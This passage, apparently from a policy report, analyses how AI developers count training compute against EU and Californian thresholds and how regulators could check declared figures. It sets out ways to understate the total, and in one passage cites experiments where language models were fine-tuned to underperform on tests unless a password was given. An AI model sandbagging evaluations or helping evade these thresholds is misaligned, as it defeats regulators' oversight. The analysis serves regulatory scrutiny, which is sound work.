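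Erben and colleagues point out that, at the average ratio of 1.4, this factor is only 1.18. But 1.18 measures how far the mean is from each estimate, and the true count can lie outside both. Taking the mean also doesn't correct a mistake in either estimate. For Model H, the mean is 2.1 × 10^23, which doesn't correspond to any work that Meta did. A developer that finds an error in one estimate should fix that estimate instead of averaging it with a sound one.

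The proposal's main text specifies the geometric mean, but the annex with the measuring instructions specifies the harmonic mean, which is lower unless the two estimates are equal. With estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean exceeds the threshold. The reasons Erben and colleagues give all concern the geometric mean, so the annex is probably wrong.

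Their 20% exemption for small items is based on the same 1.18, with the 18% rounded up. A developer would only have to certify that the untracked items stay below the limit, and would not have to document dozens of minor stages.

The 18% disagreement between methods is a poor basis for the exemption, because such a disagreement can push an estimate up or down, whereas leaving items out always pushes it down. If a developer leaves out the full 20%, the true total is 1.25 times the reported one. The developer also has to estimate the small items to know that they stay below the limit, so it could just add those rough figures to the total. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption.

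### The 30% margin

The European Commission doesn't require two estimates. Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, stays within the "overall error margin of 30%". The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete.

The 30% margin is a share of the reported number, not the true one. A report of 1.0 × 10^25 therefore allows a true count between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. If the margin were 30% of the true count, the upper limit would be 1.43 × 10^25, so the Commission's wording is stricter for developers that underreport. The word "overall" means that the margin applies to the total, so an item that makes up a twentieth of the work and is uncertain by half changes the total by at most 2.5%.

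It is less clear whether a developer may deliberately report the low end. Suppose its best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, which it believes is accurate to within 5%. If it reports 9.7 × 10^24, the true count is still within 30% of the reported number, so the report seems to meet the literal test. The developer would then claim to be below the threshold while believing it is 20% above.

The guidelines as a whole don't support this reading. The margin excuses honest errors, but it doesn't entitle a developer to lower its estimate. A notification has to give the amount of compute "estimated by the provider", and this developer has estimated 1.2 × 10^25. The developer also has to document its assumptions and uncertainties, which would reveal the higher figure. Above all, the AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and non-binding guidelines can't raise it to 1.3 × 10^25.

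The choice is harder when a developer has two honest estimates on either side of the threshold, say 9.6 × 10^24 from the architecture and 1.12 × 10^25 from chip-hours. Each is within 30% of the other, and the Commission leaves the choice of method to the provider. The developer can defend the lower figure if it has a reason to trust it more, such as complete token logs for the architecture estimate and only a guessed utilisation for the chip-hours one. Without such a reason, its best estimate is somewhere between the two, and the geometric mean of 1.04 × 10^25 is a sensible figure to report. The mean is less useful when the estimates differ by more than a factor of 1.69, because the higher one is then more than 30% above it.

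### When to notify

A provider that learns its model will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts, and an estimate above the threshold triggers the duty to notify. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep comparing actual and expected compute with the threshold throughout training and any later development, including after release.

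The two weeks therefore start when the forecast changes. A provider that decides in June to extend its reinforcement learning may have to notify in June, even if the model won't reach the 10^25 threshold until September. The Commission's test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition.

Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's knowledge usually grows:

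| Stage | Typical time | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the data centre | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count and amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested settings and a better forecast |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and compute budget |
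| End of the run | 2 to 6 months after the start | Compute used in the run |

They would start the notice period when the developer commits the chips. If that happens ten days before training, the notice is due four days into the run. Their summary is less consistent, because it puts the first notice three to four weeks before training but says the developer is sufficiently certain only one to three weeks before. They also propose a fuller submission after training and another when the model is final. This makes sense because the first notice can contain only forecasts. For a developer that trains continuously, they would tie the notice to the decision to adopt a plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

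In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that, before a large training run, companies disclose the expected compute, the start and end dates and a description of the data. Governments could then check whether the figures are consistent. Companies may object that expected compute reveals their costs and the likely strength of the model, so Belfield leaves open whether they should publish it or give it only to trusted bodies such as their home government.

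### What to report and keep

The notification must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe the method, including any approximations. The developer should compare the unrounded number with the threshold, because an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 exceeds the 10^25 threshold but rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which does not.

Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP also need a compute record, because Annex XI of the AI Act requires their technical documentation to include the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep the utilisation forecast from their experiments and the assumptions behind the estimate, in addition to the architecture and chip records that the two methods need.

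Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. A provider that fails to notify can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can classify the model without the provider's cooperation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the requests concerned safety, security and copyright, but the same power covers other compliance documents, and providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

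### An example of a model record

The following record is for an invented mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters. Its developer applied the Commission's rules for the cumulative total. Operations are in units of 10^24.

| Work counted | Main inputs | From architecture | From hardware | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 26 trillion tokens, plus 4% for attention | 8.1 | 8.4 (5.9 million H100-hours at 40%) | 5% |
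| Private synthetic data | 3 trillion tokens, including discarded ones, from another firm's model; its 100 billion active parameters are a guess | 0.6 | No records | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 trillion tokens | 0.03 | 0.03 (25,000 H100-hours at 35%) | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 trillion tokens generated and trained on; reference and reward models of the same size | 2.4 | 2.7 (7 million H100-hours at 11%) | 20% |
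| Total | | 11.1 | Incomplete | 11% if all errors point the same way |

- **Reported figure:** 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, from the architecture. The likely range is 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25.
- **Source of utilisation:** the chips' own operation counters, minus recomputed activations.
- **Differences between the methods:** in pre-training, the chips repeated some work after restarts. In reinforcement learning, evaluations ran on the same chips.
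- **Doubtful items:** the developer counted 8 × 10^23 operations for running the reference and reward models. Without them, the total is 1.03 × 10^25, still above the threshold.
- **Work left out:** evaluations, failed runs and the training of the reward model, with the chip-hours for each in a separate log.
- **First forecast, 1 March:** 9.0 × 10^24, with a high end of 9.8 × 10^24, based on 0.5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. The developer didn't notify but kept monitoring.
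- **Revised forecast, 14 June:** 1.1 × 10^25, after the developer decided to extend reinforcement learning to 4 trillion tokens. Notification was due by 28 June, and the developer sent it on 21 June.
- **Evidence:** the model's configuration files, token counts saved with each checkpoint, chip-hours by job, and the calculation for each row.

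## How far a developer could understate the total

A developer understates its training compute when it reports less than the applicable rule would give if applied in good faith. A low figure is not always an understatement, because the European Commission lets developers leave out a good deal of work, and some of its wording supports two readings. A single itemised account is the easiest way to see how much each choice changes the total.

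Another invented example is a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters. Its developer pre-trained it on 24 trillion tokens, including text generated by a parent model with 200 billion active parameters. The developer then used reinforcement learning on tasks that ordinary programs can score, so it needed no reward model. It has released neither the parent model nor the generated text.

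| Work | Calculation | Operations (10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 50 billion × 24 trillion | 7.2 |
| Attention in pre-training | About 10% of the line above | 0.7 |
| Synthetic text, including discarded samples | 2 × 200 billion × 3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rollouts | 2 × 50 billion × 8 trillion | 0.8 |
| Updates on half of the rollout tokens | 6 × 50 billion × 4 trillion | 1.2 |
| Reference-model passes | 2 × 50 billion × 4 trillion | 0.4 |
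| Total | | 11.5 |

The total of 1.15 × 10^25 operations is 15% above the EU's higher threshold. To avoid the presumption of systemic risk, the developer would have to remove 1.5 × 10^24 operations from the count.

### What each choice does to the total

| Count | Total (10^24) | Standing under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| All six items | 11.5 | Good-faith count |
| Reference-model passes left out | 11.1 | Unclear |
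| Synthetic text published | 10.3 | Permitted |
| Synthetic text published and attention left out | 9.6 | Unclear |
| The same, with reference-model passes left out and rollouts published | 8.4 | Unclear |
| Pre-training tokens reported as 19 trillion | 9.9 | False |
| Parameter updates only | 9.1 | False as a cumulative total |
| Pre-training only, by 6ND | 7.2 | False as a cumulative total |

Publishing the synthetic text still leaves the total 3% above the threshold. To get below it, the developer also has to make at least one doubtful choice. If it makes all of them, it can reduce the good-faith count by 27% without stating anything plainly untrue.

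A broader definition raises the total much more. If the parent model trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Repeating every forward pass in pre-training to save memory adds 2.4 × 10^24 operations. If experiments took as many operations as the six items combined, the total under the broader definition is 4.9 × 10^25.

The Allen Institute for AI's ratio of development compute to final training compute was 0.5 for the earlier OLMo models, which is lower than that assumption, and 4.6 for Olmo 3, which is higher. The institute counted synthetic text separately for Olmo 3, so the ratios are applied here only to the other five items. This gives a broad count between 4.3 × 10^25 and 8.5 × 10^25. The upper end is probably too high because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

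These figures all describe the same model, but the largest is twelve times the smallest. Most of that range comes from different definitions of training compute. A regulator comparing two developers' totals therefore has to check first that both used the same definition.

A developer in the United States would need to do ten times as much of everything to be in a similar position. Counted in good faith by the EU method, its total would be 1.15 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue for leaving it out without publishing anything, which would lower the total to 1.03 × 10^26. Leaving out attention as well would lower it to 9.6 × 10^25, below the state's threshold.

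### Choices that the text permits

Under the guidelines, developers need not count a parent model's training, exploratory experiments or recomputed activations, so leaving them out does not understate the total, however large they are.

A developer could also publish its synthetic text and leave out the compute used to generate it, because the wording of the exemption for public data covers text that the developer generated and published itself. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that synthetic data may be hard to tell from other public data, but this hardly applies to a developer that knows exactly how much compute it used to generate the text.

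*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", for behaviour that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its purpose and saves the firm money. Publishing text only to lower the count meets all three conditions, although rivals could then train on the text for free.

The exemption is less certain if the developer publishes only part of what the parent generated. Suppose the parent generated 3 trillion tokens, and the developer trained on 1 trillion of them and published only those. The Commission treats the compute spent on discarded samples as part of the compute needed to produce the ones a developer keeps, so all 1.2 × 10^24 operations could drop out, leaving a total of 1.03 × 10^25. On a stricter reading, the 8 × 10^23 operations spent on the 2 trillion unpublished tokens still count, which brings the total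 to 1.11 × 10^25.

### Choices that the text leaves unclear

A full count includes the compute used for attention. The Commission offers a shortcut that leaves this out, but only for some dense models. A developer could still argue that using the shortcut with active parameters is common practice, and that leaving out 6 or 7% is well within the 30% error margin.

That defence is reasonable for a model at 5 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^25, where counting attention doesn't change whether the developer has to notify the Commission, but at 1.03 × 10^25 it does. The margin also depends on the provider's "best judgement", and a developer that has calculated the attention term no longer believes that 9.6 × 10^24 is its best estimate. If it deletes the term, it is making a false report, even though leaving attention out would be an acceptable approximation if it had never done the calculation.

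The reference-model passes, which the Commission doesn't mention, are too small to matter here unless the developer combines them with other omissions.

Rollouts count as private synthetic data, so if the developer published all 8 trillion rollout tokens, it could claim the exemption for public data and remove another 8 × 10^23 operations. If it also published the parent's text, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, with attention still included. The argument for the exemption is weak, because nobody else had access to the rollouts when the model trained on them. Few developers would want to publish their rollouts anyway, since they show how a model works through problems and would help competitors copy it.

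### False statements

The AI Act itself refers to cumulative compute, so reporting only pre-training compute contradicts it. A developer therefore can't defend the figure of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP by arguing that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, and regulators would otherwise have to remeasure a model after every round of fine-tuning. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. In this account, reinforcement learning adds 30% to pre-training compute with attention included, so the second reason, that the addition is small, no longer holds for such a model.

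Reporting only the parameter updates, at 9.1 × 10^24, uses the narrow definition, which the Commission reserves for models without systemic risk.

A developer can also apply the right method to false inputs. If it reports 19 trillion pre-training tokens instead of 24 trillion, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^24, even though the arithmetic is correct. It can also lower the total by describing a useful batch of synthetic data as a failed experiment, or by reporting 8.9 × 10^24 on the grounds that the true count is within 30% of that figure.

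A low figure is less likely to deceive anyone if the developer states what it covers. A developer that writes "7.2 × 10^24, pre-training only" has a bad legal argument, but a regulator can see what is missing and add it. However, a developer that puts itself below the threshold has no notification to send, so its doubtful choices may appear only in internal records that the AI Office has to request.

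### Dividing the work between firms

A developer can also lower its total by reorganising the work, and still report it accurately. Suppose it stops after pre-training and another firm does the reinforcement learning. The original developer's total is 9.1 × 10^24, including attention and the synthetic text, and the other firm adds 2.4 × 10^24. That is less than a third of the original, so the gap in the one-third rule applies and neither firm has crossed 10^25.

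This works only if the firms are independent. The Commission counts any work done on a provider's behalf toward the same model, and if a firm has a model built for it and then releases it, the Commission treats that firm as the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. If the other firm trains the model through an online service while the original developer keeps the weights, control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. Casper and colleagues similarly define a "developer" to include several legal entities in a formal partnership.

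For firms that really are independent, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) offers a stricter test, which counts fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several together. The paper proposed this rule for the now rescinded American executive order, but it would fit this case. The other firm's 2.4 × 10^24 operations exceed the 15% threshold, so the combined total would be 1.15 × 10^25.

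The 15% comes from the smallest improvement that they consider detectable, a 2% fall in prediction error. In the scaling law they use, error falls with compute to the power of 0.15, which gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute. The calculation assumes that extra training works like more pre-training, and reinforcement learning often doesn't. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score rose from 48 to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95% on a set of mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer, but a 15% rule would have ignored the extra training altogether.

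A developer could also divide the work by spreading one training run over many devices in different places. Yew and colleagues suggest that this could make compute very hard to measure, and so give developers an excuse for not knowing that they had crossed the threshold. The excuse seems weak for an ordinary language model, because the architecture-based method works wherever the chips are.

### Releasing an intermediate model

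The developer could instead release the pre-trained model at 9.1 × 10^24 operations, do the reinforcement learning a few months later and present the result as a new model. This would not lower the total in the EU, because the Commission includes the compute a provider uses for further work on its own model, even after release.

California's SB 53 reaches a similar result by counting later modifications. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, counted fine-tuning only when the original model had already exceeded 10^26 operations, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25 without the bill applying.

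If a law exempts open resources, a developer could publish an intermediate model and then build on it as though it were someone else's. Casper and colleagues' six-month rule for a developer's own releases is meant to prevent this. The Commission doesn't need such a rule because it counts inherited weights whether or not they are public.

A related technique, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The EU total includes the training of both the small model and the enlarged one, so the developer can't leave out the earlier stage. But Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion uses 20 to 76% less compute than training the large model from scratch, and they suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24. That would single out one of many efficient methods. If better methods make 10^25 too lenient, lowering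 the threshold for every model would be fairer and wouldn't require the regulator to identify the technique.

### Distilling from an unreleased parent

The parent model in the account took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, more than twice the threshold. The developer does not intend to sell it and uses it only to improve the smaller model. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a parent an "incognito" model.

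In the EU, the rules may not cover the parent while it stays inside the company, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model counts as being on the market if a firm uses it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Using the parent to write much of a commercial model's training text could meet that description, although the Commission gives no such example. If it does, the developer has to notify the Commission of the parent, whatever the smaller model's total is.

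American law is clearer about a parent model trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's act applies once training starts, so it covers the developer even if the parent model is kept private.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two further remedies. The first would apply the duties to every model whose parent exceeded the threshold. This would solve the incognito problem completely but also catch tiny models distilled from large ones. The second would lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to a tenfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring the EU threshold down to 10^24, which the model in the account would exceed on pre-training alone.

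The tenfold figure is hard to support as a general rule. Some of the evidence for it concerns how much smaller a distilled model is than its parent, not how much compute distillation saves. In the comparison of language models at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That would put the adjusted threshold at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator would also have to decide whether a model counts as distilled if its training data includes a small amount of text written by the parent.

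### Stopping just below the line

The developer's simplest option is to train a little less. If it actually stops pre-training at 19 trillion tokens, the total is 9.9 × 10^24 and the report is true.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are relatively hard to circumvent because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable and less dangerous model. The argument is sound for large reductions but weak near the threshold. Here the developer uses 14% fewer operations, and by the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, prediction error rises by a little over 2%, which users might not notice.

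The developer may also be able to make up the lost performance after release by letting the model do more work on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute without reducing performance. The EU total excludes this extra compute because it covers only work done before deployment. They propose adding an equivalent amount to the training total, but concede that the rule would be hard to enforce and that the expense of each answer already discourages developers from doing this. Their worked example also mistakenly describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three orders of magnitude instead of four.

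In the EU, the Commission can already respond to an understated total by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises on the Act.

Designation depends on evidence of what the model can do, which a developer can also influence. Yew and colleagues describe developers choosing benchmarks on which their model looks ordinary, or training it to underperform on purpose. They cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned language models to do poorly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password. Developers commonly choose tests that flatter their models, and it would be hard to prove that one had chosen tests to make its model look weak. Training a model to underperform is much closer to fraud than choosing tests selectively.

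Casper and colleagues suggest adding a separate threshold for development cost. A developer that replaces machine-written training data with human-written data performs fewer operations but spends more, so it would have trouble staying below both thresholds. The cost threshold wouldn't prevent a developer from staying below both by training for a shorter time.

### Who would gain

How much these options help a developer depends on how far its model is above the threshold. If other developers' totals divide up as in the account, the permitted and doubtful choices can bring a model below 10^25 only if its good-faith count is under about 1.37 × 10^25. Reporting only pre-training raises that limit to 1.6 × 10^25. To get below the threshold, a developer would have to understate the count by four fifths for a model at 5 × 10^25, and by more than nine tenths for one above 10^26. The developers of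 the largest models would have to lie so much that the number of chips alone might reveal it.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the cumulative number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

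| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

On the median figures, about 53 models will have been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. The method implies that models are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, so about 7 of the 53 should fall between 1.0 and 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 11 between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^25. These counts are rough because the forecast leaves out less prominent models and includes some that nobody offers in the EU.

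Some of those developers would gain little from understating. A company with another model far above the threshold already needs staff and procedures for systemic risk, so hiding a smaller model saves only part of the cost. The incentive is strongest for a company whose largest model is slightly above the threshold. In the EU that could be a fairly small company, because the duties don't depend on revenue. A small company gains less in the American states, where most duties begin only at $500 million in yearly revenue.

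The savings are uncertain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. Neither figure is specific to systemic-risk duties. At $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, the operations in the account cost about $13 million, and 17% of that is $2.2 million. The maximum fine for failing to notify is at least €15 million, which is more than all the compute cost.

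Instead of understating its compute, a developer slightly above the threshold can notify the Commission and argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds 10^25. It also doesn't tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. At 1.15 × 10^25, with other models above 10^26, this developer may have a good case.

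### Evidence of actual understatement

In June 2025, Yew and colleagues reported that few cases of firms working around the AI Act had been documented so far, so they relied on precedents from other industries. Chrysler, for example, imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under environmental rules. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that reduced emissions during tests. These cases show that firms work around rules by both lawful and unlawful means, but not how often AI developers do so.

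The lack of documented cases in mid-2025 is weak evidence about current practice, because developers had much less reason to understate their compute then. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

DeepSeek-V3's $6 million budget is the best-known figure that covers only part of the total, but it is a poor example of misreporting because DeepSeek stated what the figure left out.

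If developers were stopping just below 10^25, or understating their counts to get there, unusually many models should fall just under the threshold and unusually few just over it. This pattern would be hard to detect because few models are expected near the threshold. In the forecast above, even a range as wide as 1.0 to 1.37 × 10^25 contains only about 7 models, and chance alone could easily make that 4 or 10. The architecture-based and hardware-based estimates in Erben and colleagues' sample also differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is wider than that range. An outside estimate could therefore place a model on the wrong side of the threshold even if its developer had reported everything correctly.

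If fewer models than expected exceed the 10^25 threshold, that wouldn't prove that developers are understating their compute. The cause could also be lawful restraint, slower growth in compute or developers publishing less. Kumar and Manning note that regulation may make it less attractive to release models above the threshold, and their forecast doesn't allow for this. To tell these causes apart, a regulator would need the developers' own itemised accounts, including those for models they placed below the threshold.

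## Checking a declared figure from outside

A regulator can check a declared figure against public information, then against cloud providers' records or the developer's own logs if the figure looks wrong. How well each check works depends on how the developer lowered the count.

The invented model used earlier has 50 billion active parameters and a good-faith total of 1.15 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its pre-training took 5.5 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and the synthetic text and reinforcement learning took another 10.1 million hours at about 10%. The developer might claim 19 trillion pre-training tokens instead of the actual 24 trillion and report 9.9 × 10^24. Or it might use accurate inputs but report only the 7.2 × 10^24 from pre-training, wrongly leaving out the synthetic text and reinforcement learning.

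| Check, from least to most intrusive | Would it catch the false token count? | Would it catch the pre-training-only figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Published size, data and chip-hours | Only a much larger lie | Only if the chip-hours cover all the work |
| Comparison of the two methods | Only if utilisation comes from a separate source | No, if both estimates cover pre-training alone |
| Capability | Unlikely | Unlikely |
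| Cluster size and power | No | No |
| Cloud providers' records | Perhaps, with detailed workload data | Yes, for work on that provider's chips |
| Staff disclosures | Yes, if someone who has seen the logs comes forward | Yes, if someone knows what is missing |
| Logs and checkpoints | Yes, if the inspector picks the right stretch | Yes for later training, no for discarded text |

### Figures the developer has published

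The cheapest check is to work out the utilisation that a claim implies:

U = claimed operations ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

If a developer falsely declared 19 trillion tokens, pre-training would appear to take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, including attention. Over 5.5 million H100-hours, that implies a utilisation of 32%, which is low but believable, so this check would not expose the lie. A claim of 10 trillion tokens would imply 17%, which would give a regulator reason to question it.

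The pre-training-only figure implies 37% if the developer publishes only the pre-training hours, but 13% if it publishes the hours for the whole project. The developer would have to explain the lower percentage, which may have an innocent cause, such as evaluations or failed runs on the same chips.

Erben and colleagues suggest a similar test, which infers chip-hours from the electricity used in training. Providers have to document this electricity use under Annex XI of the AI Act. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, pre-training would have used 7.7 gigawatt-hours and the whole project about 22. If a developer counted energy for all the work but operations for only part of it, the two figures would not match. Company-wide environmental reports are less useful because they combine the model's energy use with that of everything else the company runs.

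A regulator can also compare the architecture-based estimate with the hardware-based one. The tenfold limit that Erben and colleagues propose is very lenient, since a developer could leave almost nine tenths of the operations out of one estimate and still pass. A gap that large doesn't prove dishonesty, because Model H came close to it for what look like innocent reasons. It would be more useful to ask the developer to explain any gap above a factor of two.

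Comparing the two estimates won't reveal that the declared figure covers only pre-training if both estimates stop there. It also won't reveal a false token count if the developer calculated its utilisation from the architecture. Erben and colleagues concede that triangulation can't reliably detect fraud, because the provider supplies all the inputs.

### Capability that looks too high

Prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, so a regulator could in principle estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. The method is useful because it doesn't depend on what the developer chose to count. For example, reinforcement learning improves the model whether or not the developer reports it.

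The trouble is that small differences in performance correspond to large differences in compute. If error falls with compute to the power b, a model whose error is 5% lower than expected would have used

0.95^(−1/b)

times the expected compute. This is 1.4 times for the exponent of 0.15 that Pistillo and Villalobos use, and 2.1 times for an exponent of 0.07, which is typical of the fits in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. The false token count understates the total by a factor of about 1.2, which is smaller than either. The pre-training-only figure understates it by a factor of 1.6, which falls between the two. In both cases the model would perform only a few per cent better than its declared compute suggests, and the developer could attribute that to better data.

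A regulator that inferred DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute from its test performance, using Llama 3.1 405B for comparison, would have overestimated it roughly tenfold. Distillation also makes the inferred figure too high, and training a model to do badly on tests makes it too low.

### Estimates of undisclosed models

Epoch AI estimates training compute for many models whose developers publish no total. It uses the same two methods developers use, but for the most secretive companies it has to reconstruct the inputs from press reports, statements by executives, prices and test scores.

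Its assumptions for GPT-4.5, which it used to estimate the cost of that model, show how much uncertainty this leaves. Converted into operations, with an assumed utilisation of 30 to 50%, its ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run give

- lowest: 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 9 × 10^25
- highest: 100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.50 ≈ 7 × 10^26

The highest figure is almost eight times the lowest, and the American threshold of 10^26 falls between them.

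Epoch AI sorts the compute estimates in its database by confidence. It expects the best ones to be accurate within a factor of 3, the next group within a factor of 10, and the speculative ones within a factor of 30. Even in the best group, an estimate of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25.

These estimates are hard to check because developers of closed models seldom publish the true figure afterwards. Accurate estimates for open models are only weak evidence that estimates for closed models are accurate, since developers of open models have already published most of the inputs. Even published inputs can mislead, as the Commission's estimate for Model H shows.

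The same evidence is missing for closed models released in 2026, and an outsider estimating their training compute now also has to guess how much reinforcement learning added to the total.

Outside estimates can help a regulator decide which developers to ask for records. If the best estimate of a model's training compute is 10^26 FLOP and its developer claims it used less than 10^25, the regulator has good reason to request the records. An outside estimate can't establish whether a model within a factor of two of the threshold is above or below it.

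### Clusters and power

A developer can't perform more operations than its chips allow, so the size of its cluster limits how much compute it could have used. Regulators could map large clusters from company announcements, mandatory disclosures by owners and chip sellers, or, as a last resort, satellite images and energy tracking. The rescinded American executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s.

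That limit is far too high for the EU's purposes. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about three days. A developer willing to wait 90 days needs far fewer chips:

| Total operations | H100s needed for 90 days at 40% utilisation | Power at 1.4 kilowatts per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,300 | 5 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 33,000 | 46 megawatts |

Erben and colleagues argue that detection is feasible because few companies have clusters big enough to exceed the threshold. The argument is much stronger for a threshold of 10^26 than for one of 10^25, where a few thousand rented chips are enough to exceed it.

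Cluster size is most useful for ruling companies out and for finding those that have declared nothing. It is weak evidence of how much compute a large company used to train any one model. Meta, for example, announced that it would acquire 350,000 H100s. These could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours, but a company with that many chips also uses them to run experiments and serve users.

A regulator also couldn't tell from a short list of declarations that some were missing, because the expected number is so uncertain. Erben and colleagues' forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

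### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A regulator could compare these records with the declared figure. In the example, the records would show 15.6 million chip-hours, nearly three times what pre-training needed.

The regulator would still have to work out what the extra hours were for. Running thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks suggests a training run, and Erben and colleagues think that software could classify workloads more precisely from data traffic and other measurements. But a model generating rollouts performs the same kind of computation as a model answering customers, so a classifier could easily mistake one for the other. Simple billing data gives only an upper limit on training compute and wouldn't expose the false token count.

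A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies, or buy synthetic text generated on another firm's chips. A cloud provider's records are least independent when the provider is closely linked to the developer or part of the same company.

The EU's legal reach is also limited. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments, above all the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to support a declaration. Honest developers could use it to settle doubts easily, but those a regulator most wants to check would not take part.

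To find undeclared runs, governments could require cloud companies to identify customers that rent large amounts of compute, as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter version. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. This would catch a developer that fails to notify, but a developer could still forecast a low figure and extend the run later.

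### Staff disclosures

An employee may know facts that the other checks can't establish, for example that the developer decided not to count reinforcement learning, or that it called a useful batch of synthetic data a failed experiment. Internal messages can also show whether the developer believed its own figure.

The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches. The European Commission says its AI Act Whistleblower Tool lets people with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously. The tool is for violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An understated compute figure fits that description only indirectly, by letting a model escape safety duties.

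California's SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the act, but only those whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the token logs might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

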